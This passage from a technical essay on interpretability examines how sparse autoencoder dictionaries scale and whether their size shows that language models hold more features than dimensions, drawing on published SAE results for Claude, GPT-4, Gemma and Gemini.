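Learning is a bigger obstacle than storage. If all the combinations are equally common, each property appears in one input out of ten and each complete description in one out of a million. A feature that occurs with probability *p* is missing from *U* independent samples with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) applies this formula to the activations that train an SAE, but it also applies to the data that train a network. After a million inputs, a given combination has a 37% chance of not having appeared. After only a hundred inputs, a given colour has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of not having appeared. On average, it takes about 14 million inputs for every combination to appear at least once. In a factored code, by contrast, the vectors for 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 combinations determine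 all the others.

A conjunction code can also need far more weights. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the factored code's sixty directions take about 246,000 numbers if each is learned independently, while the conjunction code's million directions take about 4.1 billion. If later units learn about each combination separately, a unit that responds to all red objects has to learn the same response for each of 100,000 red combinations.

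These drawbacks may help explain why some of the small transformers described earlier used about 10 dimensions when they had room for a joint code of up to 242. But the drawbacks apply only if the network learns each combination separately. If it instead computes combinations from simpler features, for instance with the shared neurons that Hänni and colleagues describe, the number of weights need not grow in proportion to the number of combinations.

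Some combinations are also much more common than others in real data. A network might learn a separate direction for a frequent combination such as "New York" and represent unusual ones as sums of the directions for their simple properties. The number of features would then be the number of simple properties plus the number of combinations common enough to be worth learning.

### What a growing dictionary should show

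The researcher sets the size of an SAE's dictionary, but measuring how the reconstruction error changes as the dictionary grows might give some idea of how many features the network has. The error should stop falling at sixty latents if the code is factored, but if the code is conjunctive with perpendicular directions, it should keep falling until there is a latent for every combination in the data.

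The prediction for the factored code depends on the sparsity setting. If a TopK SAE can use six latents per input, sixty latents are enough to reconstruct every object, and adding more doesn't reduce the error. If it can use only one, the error keeps falling until the dictionary has a million latents, although the network has only sixty features. An L1 penalty has a similar effect. Merged latents lower L1, so the loss can keep improving as the dictionary includes more combinations.

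Continued growth in the number of latents is therefore compatible with both codes. If the number levelled off while it was still small, and reconstruction was accurate, that would be much better evidence for a factored code.

### What published dictionaries show

No large dictionary has levelled off in this way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

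| SAE | Latents | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The share of dead latents probably rose because training failed to use them, rather than because the SAEs were running out of features to find. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents until they changed how training starts and added a loss that brings dead latents back into use. A latent could also count as dead while working correctly if it represents something that occurs less than once in 10 million tokens.

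Templeton and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as a power law when they used more computing power. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error, with one part that shrinks as the dictionary grows and a constant part that remains however many latents are added. With 32 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary cuts the shrinking part by about 11%. They suggest that the constant part may be unstructured noise. It limits the accuracy of the reconstruction, but not the number of features. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, as they would if they had more features, more combinations or both.

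The gains from enlarging a dictionary can also seem to level off because it has too little training. On a layer of the language model Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary from 32,000 to 64,000 latents raised the explained variance by only 0.4 percentage points when training used 128 million tokens. With ten times as many tokens, the same doubling raised it by 2.2 points. With that much training, the number of distinct activations an SAE needed roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size.

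Even when a method sets the dictionary size automatically, that size depends on how fine the researcher makes the distinctions. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds regions of activation space to a dictionary until new inputs stop requiring them. On three layers of Gemma-2-2B, it stopped at 42–44 regions for computer code, 50–62 for mathematics and 58–89 for chat. Because these numbers depend on the chosen resolution, they can't be counts of everything the model represents.

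It is unclear what the additional latents in larger dictionaries represent. Peng and colleagues found that their larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added a longer tail of rare ones. In k-means, which puts each vector in exactly one group, all the clusters became narrower as their number increased. The larger SAEs therefore did more than divide the inputs into smaller groups. In the largest Gemini dictionary, the researchers found 114,762 pairs in which one latent was a narrower case of another, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. A person is hard to describe as a sum of broader properties, so some of the rare latents probably represent rare features. Other latents, such as the one for calorie questions about fast food, look more like combinations.

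### Continuous features and effective counts

Dictionaries can also grow because some features take a continuous range of values. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature. A feature that is either on or off needs one latent, so an SAE with *N* latents finds the *N* most common features. A feature whose values form a curve or surface (a manifold), such as the circle of weekdays, can use many latents.

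Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β when it has *n* latents. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large increases the number of features found only about fivefold. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up so many of the latents.

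Combinations could take up latents in the same way. The model rules out merging by assuming that each latent belongs to one feature, but the six factors together could count as one large feature. With an L1 penalty, that feature could take up as many as a million latents while rarer features had none.

It is unclear whether real SAEs use their latents this way. In Michaud and colleagues' tests, SAEs used more than 10,000 latents to represent some hollow spheres. When the strength of the feature also varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They also estimate α at 0.5–0.7 from how quickly firing rates fall with rank in two Gemma SAEs. But the exponents they measured, 0.57 and 0.74, correspond to 1 + α in their formula, which would make α negative, a case the model doesn't cover.

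Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They count "effective features", a measure that gives less weight to latents that fire rarely or weakly. If latent *i* has a share $p_i$ of the total activation across a dataset, the effective number is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

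For one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active but the effective number was 5,600. On a small network that had learned a parity task, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that the plateau reflects the network's structure and not an arbitrary subdivision, but a plateau shows only that the count is stable. For the six-factor objects, a dictionary of individual properties gives *F* = 60 and a dictionary of complete descriptions gives *F* = 1,000,000, even if both describe the same factored activations. The measure depends on the dictionary as much as a simple count does. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute number.

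### More concepts than dimensions

A common argument for superposition is that language models know far more concepts than their layers have dimensions. For example, an SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimates that if each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE, or more than a billion.

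This argument assumes that everything the model has learned about has its own direction. But a factored code could represent an intersection by combining the directions for its two streets, so a thousand directions would be enough for all 499,500 possible pairs of a thousand streets. The coffee shop is harder because its address doesn't follow from its name, but the model might still store the address in its weights and retrieve it from the words of the name, without having a direction for the shop.

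Dictionary size is a similarly weak argument for superposition. Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini dictionary had 131,072 latents for vectors with 3,072 dimensions, about 43 per dimension. But 513 features form 131,328 pairs, so every latent could represent a pair of features from a set small enough to have perpendicular directions. The 11.7 million latents still in use in the largest Claude dictionary could represent pairs of fewer than 5,000 features. Anthropic hasn't published that model's width, but the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a guess of about 8,200 or 12,000 dimensions.

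The latents are very unlikely to all be pairs, and researchers could check this. If the Gemini latents were pairs of 513 perpendicular features, their directions would span only 513 of the 3,072 dimensions, and each would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with 1,022 others. Michaud and colleagues found that latents in Gemma SAEs were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. As with feature splitting, either shared parts or closely packed features could explain this.

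Factoring reduces the number of directions a network needs, but that number can still exceed the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the identity of the current token is a single factor with 50,257 values, and a code with a direction for each value would have about 65 directions per dimension. Tokens can share parts such as grammatical class or spelling, but a later layer may still need to recognise a particular name that doesn't follow from those parts. Names suit superposition because few are active at once. In Garg and colleagues' formulas, the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so adding more rare names requires few extra dimensions.
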